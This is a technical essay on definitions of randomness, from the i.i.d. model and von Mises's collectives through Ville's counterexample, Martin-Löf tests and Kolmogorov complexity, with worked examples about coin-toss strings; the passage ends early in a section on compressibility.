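# Defining randomness: tests, compression and betting compared with the i.i.d. model of data

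## What does the i.i.d. assumption say?

Randomness has several technical meanings. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers usually call data random when they model them as independent draws from a single probability distribution. This model, called i.i.d. for "independent and identically distributed", describes the source of the data. In 1919 the Austrian mathematician Richard von Mises began another line of work, on whether one given sequence of outcomes is random, whatever its source. Later mathematicians variously defined a random sequence as one that passes every statistical test a computer could carry out, one that no short program can print, or one that no gambler can get rich betting on. Downey and Hirschfeldt (2024) survey the large field that grew out of these definitions in *Algorithmic Randomness*. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk went further and rebuilt probability theory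 on betting, under the name of game-theoretic probability. Machine learning uses very little of this work, and its textbooks tend to state the i.i.d. assumption early with little discussion.

### The model in symbols

Let X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ stand for the results of n tosses of a coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. These variables are i.i.d. if there is one number q, the probability of heads, such that for every sequence x₁, …, xₙ of zeros and ones

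P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(xₙ), where p(1) = q and p(0) = 1 − q.

"Identically distributed" means that the same p stands in every factor. "Independent" means that the joint probability is a plain product, so that someone who has seen the first nine tosses still has probability q for heads on the tenth. For a sequence with k heads the product comes to qᵏ(1−q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which depends on how many heads there are and not on where they fall. (Order-blindness on its own is a weaker assumption, exchangeability.)

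In machine learning, an observation normally pairs an object Xᵢ, such as an image of a handwritten digit, with its label Yᵢ. In the usual set-up, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) describe in *Statistical Learning Theory*, the training examples (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ) are independent draws from one joint distribution P over such pairs. They put no restriction on the form of P, so the object need not determine the label. For example, a person 1.80 metres tall may be a man or a woman, and P gives each label a probability. P must be the same for every example, and the learner does not know it.

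They call independent sampling "a rather strong assumption". They think it is safe for handwritten digits if many different people wrote them, but not for drug discovery. Testing a compound in the laboratory is expensive, so chemists choose carefully which ones to test, and the few that end up with labels are nothing like independent draws from the population of compounds.

The i.i.d. assumption is about random variables, not a particular dataset. Each random variable Xᵢ is a function that assigns a value to every possible outcome, and the data x₁, …, xₙ are the values these functions took on one occasion. Independence is a relation among the functions. It requires the product formula to hold for all 2ⁿ possible sequences, and a dataset is only one of them, so it is meaningless to ask whether the numbers 0, 1, 1, 0 are independent of each other. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*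 (2023) describes the learning theorist as assuming that there always is "some true but unknown distribution" behind the data. When researchers call a dataset i.i.d., they are speaking loosely about where it came from.

### Twenty zeros and twenty mixed bits

Suppose that a friend tosses a coin twenty times, writing 0 for tails, and reports

00000000000000000000

and that another friend reports

10010011011000111011.

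The second string records the first 20 of 26 real tosses of a quarter, which the Dutch computer scientist Paul Vitányi printed in an essay, *Randomness*. A fair coin gives each string a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or one in 1,048,576, but hardly anyone would believe the first friend.

Vitányi describes an adversary who offers bets on a coin that he swears is fair, and the coin lands heads a hundred times in a row. When the victim protests, the adversary replies that every sequence of a hundred tosses has the same probability and that one of them had to come up. Under classical probability theory the adversary is right, and Vitányi concludes that the theory cannot express the randomness of an individual sequence. The same problem arises with less repetitive strings. His example 01000110110000010100111001 looks well mixed, but it is the binary strings written in order: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and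 so on.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered an explanation for the surprise two centuries ago. People sort the possible outcomes into classes and find an outcome extraordinary when its class is small. Only one string of length twenty has no ones, while 167,960 have exactly eleven, as the quarter's string does, so the probability of eleven heads in twenty tosses is 0.16. This is surely part of the explanation, but the observer chooses the classes. The quarter's string is also the only member of the class of strings identical to it, so an observer who picks that class after seeing the string can find it just as extraordinary as the string with no ones.

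Comparing the fair coin with a rival source does not solve this problem. Imagine a device that tosses once and then repeats the result nineteen times. It gives twenty zeros a probability of 1/2, which is 524,288 times what the fair coin gives them and seems to be excellent evidence against the coin. But a machine built to print the second string, 10010011011000111011, gives it a probability of 1, so the ratio is twice as large. Everybody would dismiss this machine as made up to fit the string, but the i.i.d. model gives no reason to do so. The reason comes from the fact that any description of the machine must include the whole string, which is the starting point for defining randomness by compression.

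### Independence in Kolmogorov's axioms

The standard foundations of probability theory come from a short monograph by the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, published in German in 1933 and in English as *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* in 1950. Kolmogorov starts with a set E of elementary events and a family of subsets of E. Each subset A in the family has a probability P(A), a number that is never negative. P(E) equals 1, and if A and B have no element in common, the probability that one or the other occurs is P(A) + P(B). A further axiom, of continuity, deals with infinitely many events.

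Kolmogorov calls all the sets in the family "random events", orderly or not. When someone tosses a coin twice, for example, "both tosses came out the same" is a random event. He defines A and B as independent when P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B). He thought independence was the concept that gave probability theory its "peculiar stamp" and kept it from being just a chapter in the general theory of additive set functions. The book does not define a random sequence.

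Independence also means less in probability theory than in everyday speech. Two events are independent whenever the probability that both occur equals the product of their probabilities, even if they describe the same roll of a die. Let A be the event that a roll shows one or two, and B the event that it shows two or three. If the die is fair, A and B each have probability 1/3 and occur together (a two) with probability 1/6, not 1/9, so they are dependent. If the die is loaded so that one, two and three each have probability 1/4 and the other faces share the remaining 1/4, then A and B each have probability 1/2 and occur together with probability 1/4, so they are independent.

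The events contain the same faces throughout, and only their probabilities have changed. Independence is a property of those probabilities. Whether two events in the world are related is a separate question. Kolmogorov knew this, and he listed the problem of stating precisely when real events may be regarded as independent among the most important in the philosophy of science.

### Process and outcome

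Antony Eagle's *Chance versus Randomness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes the randomness of a process from the randomness of its product. Process randomness is chance. A tossed coin and a coin laid on the table may both show heads, but only the tossed coin does so by chance, so chance cannot be a feature of the result. Product randomness, or outcome randomness, is the disorder of a sequence of results, however it arose.

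Chance and disorder can each occur without the other. Twenty zeros from a fair coin are a chance outcome with no disorder. Eagle's example is a fair coin that lands heads more than 700 times in 1,000 tosses. He writes that this "quite easily could come about by chance". That is too strong, since the probability is below 10⁻³⁷, but his argument only requires that it be possible. In the other direction, he imagines a survey of incomes that takes everyone whose minute of birth ends in a 7. If birth minutes have no connection with income, the sample is as good as a random one, even though it was not selected by chance.

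Eagle, in *Probability and Randomness*, considers repeated rolls of two dice, recorded as 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else. The rolls are pure chance, and the record is i.i.d. with probability q = 1/36 of a 1. Because the record is nearly all zeros, a person who always bets on 0 will nearly always win. Eagle classifies this as a random process with a non-random product. This is disputable, because von Mises's random sequences, the collectives, may have any limiting frequency, including 1/36.

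The i.i.d. model is a special case of process randomness. A source that tends to repeat its last result can be as chancy as any coin without being i.i.d. Outcome randomness matters because people usually have the data before they know what kind of process produced it. Eagle argues that a scientist studying a new phenomenon needs some way of judging whether her list of results is disorderly before she can decide whether a probabilistic theory is worth trying.

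### P-values and e-values

Statisticians routinely test models against data, and Kolmogorov gave a rule for doing so. His monograph has a two-page section on how the mathematics relates to experience, which Vovk (2026) examines closely in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*. One of the section's two principles is that if P(A) is very small, one can be practically certain that A will not happen on a single trial. Vovk notes an unstated condition, that someone must have chosen A before the trial. Under that condition, a hundred heads in a row counts against the fair-coin model if someone named that outcome in advance.

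A p-value turns the principle into a graded measure. It is a statistic that, if the hypothesis is true, has probability at most α of being α or smaller, for every α between 0 and 1. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) uses the example of eight tosses, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, with 1 for heads, and the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Seven or more heads in eight tosses can occur in 9 ways out of 256, so the p-value is 0.035, which many scientists would accept as significant. This assumes the experimenter planned to toss eight times. If the plan was to continue until five heads came in a row, the natural p-value is the probability of getting such a run within eight tosses, which is 0.078. Whether the same tosses count as significant therefore depends on what the experimenter would have done if they had come out differently. Someone given only the eight results cannot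 work out the p-value.

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the payoff of a bet. A gambler who doubts that the coin is fair starts with one dollar and, before each toss, stakes half of what she has on heads at even odds. Heads multiplies her capital by 1.5 and tails by 0.5. If the coin is fair, these average to 1, so she can expect no profit however long she plays. On the eight tosses above she ends with 1.5⁷ × 0.5, or about $8.54. Under a fair coin, the probability of ever reaching that much is at most 1/8.54, or about 0.12, which is weaker evidence than the p-value of 0.035. But this bound holds under either stopping plan, as long as nobody has left out any tosses.

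Betting separates the two strings of twenty as intuition suggests. A gambler who stakes half her money on 0 every time turns a dollar into $3,325 on the zeros and is left with less than two cents on the quarter's string. But another gambler, whose bets are just as fair, could stake everything on each digit of the quarter's string in turn (1, 0, 0, 1, and so on) and turn a dollar into $1,048,576. Such a gambler exists for any string, so some e-value is always enormous. If a sequence counted as random only when no possible gambler could get rich betting on it, no sequence would be random, so the definition must limit which gamblers count.

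### What a computer can and cannot work out

The limit that mathematicians settled on comes from the theory of computation. A function is computable if some algorithm halts with the right answer on every input. An infinite sequence of bits is computable if an algorithm can produce its nth bit for every n. All zeros is computable, and so are some sequences that look like noise. The string 00100100001111110110 looks as patternless as the quarter's tosses, but it is the first twenty binary digits of π after the point. *An introduction to (algorithmic) randomness* (2018) uses a similar example. Every algorithm is a finite text, so all algorithms can be numbered, but the infinite sequences of bits cannot. Most sequences are therefore not computable. Every finite string is computable, because a program can simply contain it, so the randomness of a finite string has to be judged by the length of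 the program that produces it.

Some of the most useful functions in this subject are not computable but can be approximated by an algorithm. Let f be 1 for a computer program that eventually stops and 0 for one that runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm computes f for all programs. But an algorithm can approximate f from below by running the program, repeatedly outputting 0, and switching to 1 if the program stops. The output always settles on the right value, but an observer who sees a 0 can't tell whether it is final. In general, a function is approximable from below if an algorithm can print, for each input, an endless list of fractions that never decrease and that converge to the function's value. It is approximable from above if the fractions never increase instead. For example, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string is approximable from above,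 because an algorithm can run all programs in parallel and record each time a shorter one prints the string.

If we can approximate a function from both above and below, we can compute it to any accuracy by running the two approximations until they are close enough. With only one of them, we can't tell in general when to stop. When we approximate an e-value from below, the computed evidence against the hypothesis may keep increasing forever, but it never decreases.

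## Can a single sequence be random?

Von Mises published his definition in 1919, before there was any theory of computation. An applied mathematician known for his work in mechanics, he wanted probability theory to be a science of repeated events, much as mechanics is a science of motion. It would study random sequences as geometry studies lines and planes. He called such a sequence a collective (*Kollektiv*). In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* (1941), he defended making collectives infinite by noting that geometers treat straight lines as infinite, although every line we observe is finite.

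### Two axioms

Von Mises's limit axiom requires that, in an endless sequence ω₁, ω₂, ω₃, … of zeros and ones, the fraction of ones among the first N terms converge to some number p as N grows. This p is by definition the probability of a one. Probability is therefore a property of a sequence, and a single event has none. *Random Sequences* (van Lambalgen, 1987) gives the example of Rachel, who may die at forty. The frequency of death at forty differs between women who smoke heavily and drivers of sports cars, and neither frequency is the probability of Rachel's death.

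The limit axiom alone would allow 101010…, with p = 1/2. Von Mises excluded such sequences with a second condition, the randomness axiom, which concerns selection rules. A selection rule inspects the terms so far and determines, before the next term is visible, whether to take it or skip it. In symbols it is a function s that gives every finite string of zeros and ones the value 1 (take the next term) or 0 (skip it). The randomness axiom requires that, whenever a rule takes infinitely many terms,

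[s(ω₁…ω₀)·ω₁ + … + s(ω₁…ω_N₋₁)·ω_N] / [s(ω₁…ω₀) + … + s(ω₁…ω_N₋₁)] → p as N → ∞,

where ω₁…ω₀ stands for the empty string. The denominator counts the terms taken among the first N, and the numerator counts the ones among them. The rule "take every even-numbered term" picks 0000… out of 101010…, so that sequence is not a collective. Other permitted rules take the terms whose position is a prime number, or every term that follows nine ones in a row, which is how a gambler bets who believes that a zero is due. "Take the ones" is not permitted, because nobody could follow it without seeing the term first.

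A gambler can use a selection rule as a system by betting only on the terms it selects. If some rule selected a subsequence with a frequency other than p, the gambler could profit by betting at the odds fixed by p. Von Mises therefore also called his axiom the principle of the excluded gambling system. He based it on the experience of the many people who had tried to beat the casinos, and compared it to the law that rules out perpetual motion.

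The randomness axiom largely replaces the independence assumption of the i.i.d. model. Suppose we group the terms of a collective into pairs and want to know how often a pair is 11. By the axiom, a fraction p of the odd-numbered terms are ones, so a fraction p of the pairs begin with a one. The axiom also applies to the rule that selects an even-numbered term only if the term just before it was a one, so a fraction p of the selected terms are ones. A fraction p · p of the pairs are therefore 11. Von Mises could thus derive the multiplication rule that Kolmogorov used to define independence. Van Lambalgen points out that, conversely, anyone who interprets probabilities as limiting frequencies and multiplies them for successive tosses has already assumed that these selection rules do not change the frequency.

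### Kamke's objection

In 1932 the German mathematician Erich Kamke argued that there are no collectives, apart from trivial ones in which p is 0 or 1. Every infinite increasing list of positive integers gives a rule that selects the terms at those positions. For any sequence with p strictly between 0 and 1, one of these lists consists of exactly the positions of the ones. Its rule selects 1111…, where the frequency of ones is 1 rather than p, so the sequence breaks the randomness axiom.

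This rule is formally valid because its function s depends only on how many terms have gone by, and never on the term in question. It works like the strategy of the gambler who bet everything on each digit of the quarter's string in turn.

Von Mises replied that the rule uses the values in the most extreme way possible, since nobody could write down the list without knowing the outcomes. Van Lambalgen sides with him and thinks Kamke missed the point of a theory about what happens in casinos. But on that reading the axiom restricts how someone arrived at a rule, which can't be determined from a function from strings to 0 and 1. A mathematical definition therefore had to specify which functions are allowed as rules.

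### Wald and Church

Between 1928 and 1935 Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper made proposals that turned out to be equivalent. They allowed only rules that select whatever follows a fixed pattern, such as 011. This makes collectives too easy to construct. For example, writing the binary strings in order produces one with p = 1/2. Von Mises was not satisfied, because he did not think a predictable sequence could be random.

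Popper explained his version to a mathematical seminar in Vienna in February 1935, and Abraham Wald, who was in the audience, immediately responded with a better one. Wald published the full argument in 1937. He allowed any countable family of rules, meaning one whose members can be numbered. The rules that people can state in a given language form such a family, and so do algorithms, but there are too many of Kamke's lists of positions to number.

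The quickest proof that collectives exist for any such family uses the i.i.d. model. Suppose a coin with probability p of a one is tossed independently forever. A rule selects or skips each toss before it happens, so the selected tosses are again i.i.d. with the same p. By the strong law of large numbers, the frequency of ones among them converges to p with probability 1, so the frequency is wrong for any given rule with probability 0. The family is countable, and a countable union of events of probability 0 also has probability 0. The tosses therefore satisfy both axioms for every rule in the family with probability 1. This satisfied von Mises, who thought it showed that the theory was free of contradiction and that no actual calculation would ever need more than a few rules.

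In 1940 the American logician Alonzo Church proposed allowing only computable selection rules. These include practically every rule that anyone could think of, and the restriction answers Kamke's objection. The list of positions of the ones still exists, but no algorithm can produce it for a collective in Church's sense. No such collective is computable (again leaving aside p = 0 and p = 1), because an algorithm that printed the sequence could also be used to select only its ones. The binary digits of π, for example, are computable, so they are not a collective.

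Van Lambalgen thinks that Church's restriction to computable selection rules leaves out reasonable selections. For example, if two coins are tossed side by side, one can select the tosses of the first coin on which the second lands heads. This selection is needed to calculate how often both coins land heads, but as far as anybody knows, the second coin does not follow an algorithm. He concludes that the selection must be physically independent of the process that produces the sequence, and that computability is only one way to ensure this.

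### Ville's counterexample

Kamke had complained that the axioms admit no sequences. Jean Ville, a French doctoral student who had attended the same Vienna seminar, raised the opposite objection, that they admit too many. He announced his theorem in 1936 and published the proof in 1939. For any countable family of rules, there is a sequence in which ones have limiting frequency 1/2, both overall and along every infinite subsequence that the rules select, but no initial segment contains more zeros than ones.

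Ville's proof is difficult. Bienvenu and Shen (2018), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, observe that the theorem follows from a construction that Wald had already published. The construction is easiest to understand with two rules. Let rule A take the odd-numbered terms, and let rule B take every term that follows a one. Before writing each term, we check whether A alone, B alone, both, or neither will take it. Within each of these four cases, the terms alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1.

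| Position | Rules that take it | Earlier occurrences of this case | Term written | Ones minus zeros so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | A and B | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | neither | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | neither | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every case has now come up twice, so the pattern starts again, and the sequence is 11100100 repeated forever.

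Within each case, the terms alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so the ones lead the zeros by either 1 or 0. The lead in the whole sequence is the sum of the leads in the four cases, so it always lies between 0 and 4. The ones therefore never fall behind, and their frequency converges to 1/2 because a lead of at most 4 becomes negligible as the sequence grows. Rule A selects the terms in two of the cases ("A" and "A and B"), where the combined lead is at most 2, so the frequency along its subsequence also converges to 1/2. The same is true of rule B.

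The same argument works for n rules, with 2ⁿ cases. For an infinite list of rules, Wald added the rules one at a time, so far apart that the leads from earlier stages could not affect any limit. Each new case also starts with a 1, so the ones still never fall behind.

The sequence in the table is clearly not random, since a third rule, "take every eighth term", selects only zeros. Adding this rule to the family and repeating the construction gives a sequence with the same bias but a less obvious pattern. Even if the family contains every computable rule, the construction produces a sequence that is a collective by Church's definition and in which every initial segment contains at least as many ones as zeros.

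Coins do not behave like this. The probability that heads never fall behind tails during N tosses of a fair coin is about √(2/(πN)) when N is large. That is 0.18 for twenty tosses and 0.0008 for a million, and it shrinks to 0 as the tosses go on. The law that critics usually cite here is the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the frequency strays on its way to 1/2. If S is the number of heads in N tosses, then with probability 1 the ratio

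(S − N/2) / √(½ N ln ln N)

comes arbitrarily close to +1, and also to −1, infinitely often. The running frequency must therefore dip below 1/2 again and again, and in Ville's sequence it never does.

Maurice Fréchet, who had taught Ville, presented the objection at a conference in Geneva in October 1937, as part of a broad attack on collectives. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009), in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, explain why it mattered so much to French probabilists. They held that probability theory is connected to the world only through predictions whose probability is 1 or close to it. The convergence of the frequency and the law of the iterated logarithm are both such predictions, but von Mises had secured only the convergence. He could not fix this by adding selection rules, since the theorem holds for every countable family of them. Ville proposed replacing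 selection rules with gamblers who can vary their stakes, but few people at the time understood his proposal.

At Geneva, Wald protested that people who had criticised the theory for excluding some sequences were now criticising it for not excluding enough. As a repair, he proposed that if a selection rule would, with probability 1, take only finitely many tosses of a fair coin, it must also take only finitely many terms of the collective. For every property that has probability 0, there is such a rule that takes infinitely many terms from any sequence with the property, so including the rule excludes those sequences. Fréchet admired the idea but thought that it spoiled the simplicity of the theory, and nobody seems to have pursued it. With computable rules, as Bienvenu and colleagues remark, it yields exactly the sequences that Per Martin-Löf defined by statistical tests almost thirty years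 later.

### Von Mises's reply

Von Mises did not go to Geneva, but he answered Fréchet in the proceedings. He accepted Ville's theorem and saw no reason to change anything.

This was consistent with his idea of probability. If a probability is a frequency within a collective, it makes no sense to give one to a whole infinite sequence, which happens only once. In his 1940 address at a statisticians' meeting, von Mises added that a set of sequences has measure zero only relative to a chosen measure, and that there are innumerable measures to choose from. For example, the measure that suits a fair coin gives zero to the set of all sequences in which ones have frequency 1/6, but he expected such sequences from a die if a 1 stands for a six. He also denied that probability 0 means impossibility, since a result whose limiting frequency in a collective is 0 may still turn up infinitely often.

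Von Mises's position is stronger than its reception suggests. If we cut Ville's sequence for the computable rules into blocks of twenty, every possible block appears with frequency 2⁻²⁰, by the product rule. So in 18% of the blocks, the ones never fall behind the zeros, counting from the start of the block, just as with a fair coin. Blocks of any other fixed length also match the coin. Van Lambalgen shows that a version of the law of the iterated logarithm for finite sequences follows from von Mises's axioms, and he considers Ville's objection unfounded.

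The peculiarity is visible only in a running tally kept from the first term, but people keep such a tally when they have one sequence and want to know whether it came from a coin. The chance that heads never falls behind in a million tosses of a fair coin is about 1 in 1,250, and most observers who saw this happen would start to examine the coin. Collectives are good enough for calculating frequencies from other frequencies, but they are too weak as a criterion of randomness for a single sequence. Tadaki (2016), in *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness*, still calls it an "intrinsic defect" that a collective can have a property of probability 0.

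### Kolmogorov's finite tables

Neither axiom applies to twenty zeros, since any finite string can begin a collective. Kolmogorov had long thought that limiting frequencies therefore could not explain why probability theory applies to real data, which are always finite. He had also thought that a rigorous frequency theory for finite data was impossible, but in *On tables of random numbers* (1963) he withdrew that view and presented such a theory.

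Muchnik and Semenov (2003), in *On the Role of the Law of Large Numbers in the Theory of Randomness*, describe his selection rules in terms of playing cards. A table of L zeros and ones lies face down on L cards. The rule names a card, decides whether to include it, and only then turns it over. It can use everything on the cards already face up, and it can turn them in any order, which von Mises's rules could not. Now fix a minimum length n, a tolerance ε and a finite set of rules. The table is random with respect to that set if, whenever one of the rules selects at least n cards, the fraction of ones among them differs from 1/2 by less than ε. (Kolmogorov's definition covers other values of p too.)

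If the set contains every rule, Kamke's objection applies again and no table is random. Kolmogorov therefore asked how many rules there can be before random tables cease to exist. He proved that if n is at least 1/ε⁴, a random table exists for every set of fewer than

e^(2nε²(1−ε))

rules, whatever the rules are and however long the table is.

The proof is similar to the argument for Wald's theorem, but finite. Suppose we fill in the table by tossing a fair coin. For any one rule, the probability that it selects n or more cards with a frequency off by ε or more is less than e^(−2nε²(1−ε)). The probability that this happens for at least one rule is at most this bound times the number of rules, which is still below 1. So there is at least one table for which it happens under none of the rules.

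For example, suppose the table has 100 million digits and every selection of a million or more must have between 46% and 54% ones. Then n is 1,000,000, ε is 0.04, and there is a suitable table for any set of up to about 2^4,432 rules. Kolmogorov also showed that this number cannot be raised indefinitely, by constructing a set of fewer than 2^(4nε(1+5ε)) rules for which no table is suitable. In the example this comes to 2^192,000, which is far larger than 2^4,432. He tried to close the gap and failed, but Muchnik and Semenov succeeded forty years later by choosing the rules at random. They proved that for the table of 100 million digits some set of about 2^4,850 rules is too many, even if each rule fixes its list of positions in advance, so Kolmogorov's lower figure was nearly exact.

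They also found that Ville's theorem has no counterpart for finite tables, at least under one natural way of making the comparison precise. For any sufficiently small set of tables, there is a moderately sized family of rules such that, for every table in the set, some rule selects a long subsequence with a noticeably wrong frequency. Ville's kind of bias is mild by this standard, since even among tables of a million digits, one in 1,250 has it.

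Kolmogorov counted rules because he wanted to allow only simple ones, and "there cannot be a very large number of simple algorithms". There are fewer than 2^4,432 programs shorter than 4,432 bits, or about 550 characters of text. A single table of 100 million digits can therefore satisfy every selection rule that can be written as a program that short. In 1963 he left open how to measure an algorithm's complexity and promised another article on it, which appeared in 1965.

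## How do tests and compression define randomness?

Kolmogorov's 1965 article measured the complexity of a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. The Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf, who was then in Moscow to work with him, tried to define random sequences by their complexity and found that no sequence satisfies the obvious definition. In 1966 he published a definition based on statistical tests instead. With a small change in what counts as a program, defining randomness by compression turned out to give exactly the same sequences as his tests.

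### Tests that an algorithm can carry out

Ville had shown that a collective can break a law that coin tosses obey with probability 1. A definition of randomness cannot require a sequence to obey every such law, because no sequence does. For any sequence α, coin tosses differ from α with probability 1, but α does not differ from itself. Martin-Löf therefore kept only the laws whose violation an algorithm can detect. This restriction has little effect in practice because, as Vitányi points out, the laws that probability theorists have proved are all of this kind.

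A Martin-Löf test of the fair coin consists of sets U₁ ⊇ U₂ ⊇ U₃ ⊇ … of infinite sequences that meet two conditions:

- A single algorithm, given m, prints a list of finite strings, which may be endless, and Uₘ contains exactly the sequences that begin with a string on the list.
- A fair coin produces a sequence in Uₘ with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ.

In a Martin-Löf test, Uₘ is the set of sequences for which the test rejects the fair-coin hypothesis at significance level 2⁻ᵐ. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every Uₘ. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes all such tests.

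The law of large numbers gives an example. The probability that n tosses of a fair coin contain fewer than 40% or more than 60% ones is at most 2e^(−0.02n). The sum of these bounds over all n from N onwards is less than 102e^(−0.02N), which is below 2⁻ᵐ if N = 240 + 35m. Let Uₘ be the set of all sequences in which the running frequency of ones is outside the range from 40% to 60% at some point after the first 240 + 35m tosses. Uₘ has probability below 2⁻ᵐ, and an algorithm can print the strings that end at such a point, so the sets Uₘ form a Martin-Löf test. A sequence in which the frequency of ones tends to 2/3 belongs to every Uₘ and fails the test. We can construct similar tests for margins of 1%, 0.1% and so on, and any sequence in which the frequency of ones does not converge to 1/2 fails at least one of them.

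Ville's sequence passes all these tests but fails an even simpler one. Let Uₘ be the set of sequences in which the ones never fall behind the zeros during the first 4ᵐ tosses. A fair coin produces a sequence in Uₘ with probability about 0.8 · 2⁻ᵐ, and Ville's sequence is in every Uₘ.

Martin-Löf random sequences are collectives in Church's sense. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, proves this by showing that if a computable selection rule selects infinitely many terms from a Martin-Löf random sequence, those terms also form a Martin-Löf random sequence. As in the proof of Wald's theorem, terms selected from coin tosses behave like coin tosses, so any test that the selected sequence fails can be turned into a test that the original sequence fails.

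No computable sequence is Martin-Löf random. If an algorithm can print the digits of α, let Uₘ be the set of all sequences that begin with the first m digits of α. Each Uₘ has probability 2⁻ᵐ, an algorithm can print the string that defines it, and α belongs to every Uₘ, so these sets form a test that α fails. For example, the binary digits of π fail the test that compares a sequence with π. This construction doesn't work for a sequence that is not computable, because it would need an infinite table of the sequence's digits, which no algorithm can contain.

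### One test that includes all the others

Martin-Löf's main theorem is that there is a single universal test, which rejects every sequence that any test rejects. To construct it, we number all the algorithms that take a number m and print strings. Most of them do not define tests, because the strings they print have too much total probability, and no algorithm can identify exactly those that do. But we can run each one and discard any string that would raise the total probability above 2⁻ᵐ. This changes nothing for an algorithm that already defines a test, and it turns all the others into tests.

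Let V(e, m) be the set that the supervised algorithm number e gives for level m. The universal test puts into Uₘ everything in V(1, m+1), V(2, m+2), V(3, m+3) and so on. The probability of Uₘ is at most

2^(−m−1) + 2^(−m−2) + 2^(−m−3) + … = 2⁻ᵐ,

as the definition requires. (To keep the sets nested, we can replace each Uₘ by the union of all the later ones.) A sequence that fails test number e belongs to V(e, m) for every m, and hence to every Uₘ. So a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly if it passes the universal test, and a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. Classical probability theory has nothing like this, because the union of all sets of probability 0 contains every sequence.

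The universal test can show that a sequence is not random, but it can never confirm that one is. Someone who runs it on a sequence of tosses may find that the sequence begins with a string on the list for U₁₀, and can then reject the fair coin at a level of about one in a thousand. If no such string has turned up, one may still appear later. Gács (2021) explains in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* that no algorithm can also list the strings that look random, because it could then use them to construct a random sequence, and computable sequences are never random.

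Classifying sequences only as random or not random is crude. A Martin-Löf random sequence is still Martin-Löf random if we put a hundred zeros in front of it, because the tests concern the whole infinite sequence, but anyone who saw those zeros would reject the hypothesis that the coin was fair. The randomness deficiency measures this evidence against fairness. *Relations between randomness deficiencies* (2016) defines it as the largest k for which the sequence belongs to Uₖ in the universal test. It is infinite if the sequence is not random, and finite but close to 100 or higher for the sequence that begins with a hundred zeros. A fair coin produces a deficiency of k or more with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, so a deficiency of d corresponds to a p-value of 2⁻ᵈ.

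Numbering the algorithms in a different order gives a different universal test, but the two deficiencies differ by at most a constant that is the same for all sequences. The same sequences are therefore random under both tests, which was Martin-Löf's main reason for working with infinite sequences. In a letter that Bienvenu and Shen quote, he recalled that such constants "cropped up everywhere" in the theory of finite strings and that he found their arbitrariness annoying.

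### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity applies directly to finite strings. We fix a programming language in which programs are strings of zeros and ones. The complexity C(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. It resembles the size of a compressed file, except that the definition involves only decompression. Any program that prints x and stops counts as a compressed version of x, however it was found.

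Few strings have short programs, because there are few short programs. To shorten a string of n bits by more than ten bits, a program must have at most n − 11 bits. The number of such programs is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−11) = 2^(n−10) − 1,

and each prints at most one string. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so fewer than one in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits. This is true of every programming language and every compression program. Shen invites readers to imagine a company advertising software that reduces every long file to 90% of its size or less, and asks why they should not buy it. The count also makes precise Laplace's remark that orderly sequences of tosses are much rarer than disorderly ones.

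The choice of language matters less than one would expect. Let A and B be two general-purpose languages. Someone who has a program in B can put in front of it an interpreter, a program in A that runs programs written in B. The combination is a program in A, so

C_A(x) ≤ C_B(x) + c

for every string x, where c is the length of the interpreter. This works like a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that carries its own decompression software. The same inequality holds with A and B exchanged, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant that does not depend on x. Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each published this invariance theorem between 1964 and 1969. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, remarks that people often regard it as the birth of the field.

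The theorem does not say how large the constant is. Anybody can design a language in which the one-bit program 0 prints the quarter's string, 10010011011000111011, and all other programs begin with a 1. The quarter's string then has complexity 1. For strings of a million bits such tricks make little difference, but for strings of twenty bits the choice of language decides everything. (An unknown constant of c bits also means an unknown factor of up to 2ᶜ in any p-value that comes from complexity.)

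No algorithm can compute C. Suppose a million-bit algorithm did. We could then write a program that goes through all strings in order of length, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one with a complexity above ten million. This program would need only the million bits, a few hundred more for the search and 24 for the number ten million, yet it would print a string that no program of ten million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. If the algorithm is longer, we choose a larger threshold, since writing down a threshold m takes only about log₂ m bits. The argument is a rigorous version of Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words" defines that number in twelve words.

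Chaitin used the same argument to show that any sound formal theory, such as the usual axioms of set theory, can prove statements of the form "C(x) > n" only for n below some limit. Shen estimates that for most natural choices the limit is at most 100,000 or so. The recorded result of a million coin tosses almost certainly has complexity above 100,000, but set theory cannot prove it. Finding a short program for a string proves that the string is simple, but failing to find one, even after a long search, does not prove that it is complex.

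### Failing a test and being compressible

A string that fails a statistical test has a short description. For example, suppose a string of 1,000 coin tosses has 600 ones. We can describe it by giving the number of ones, which takes 10 bits, and the string's position in the alphabetical list of all 1,000-bit strings with 600 ones. There are fewer than 2⁹⁶⁶ of these, so the position takes 966 bits. The description is 976 bits long, 24 fewer than the string.

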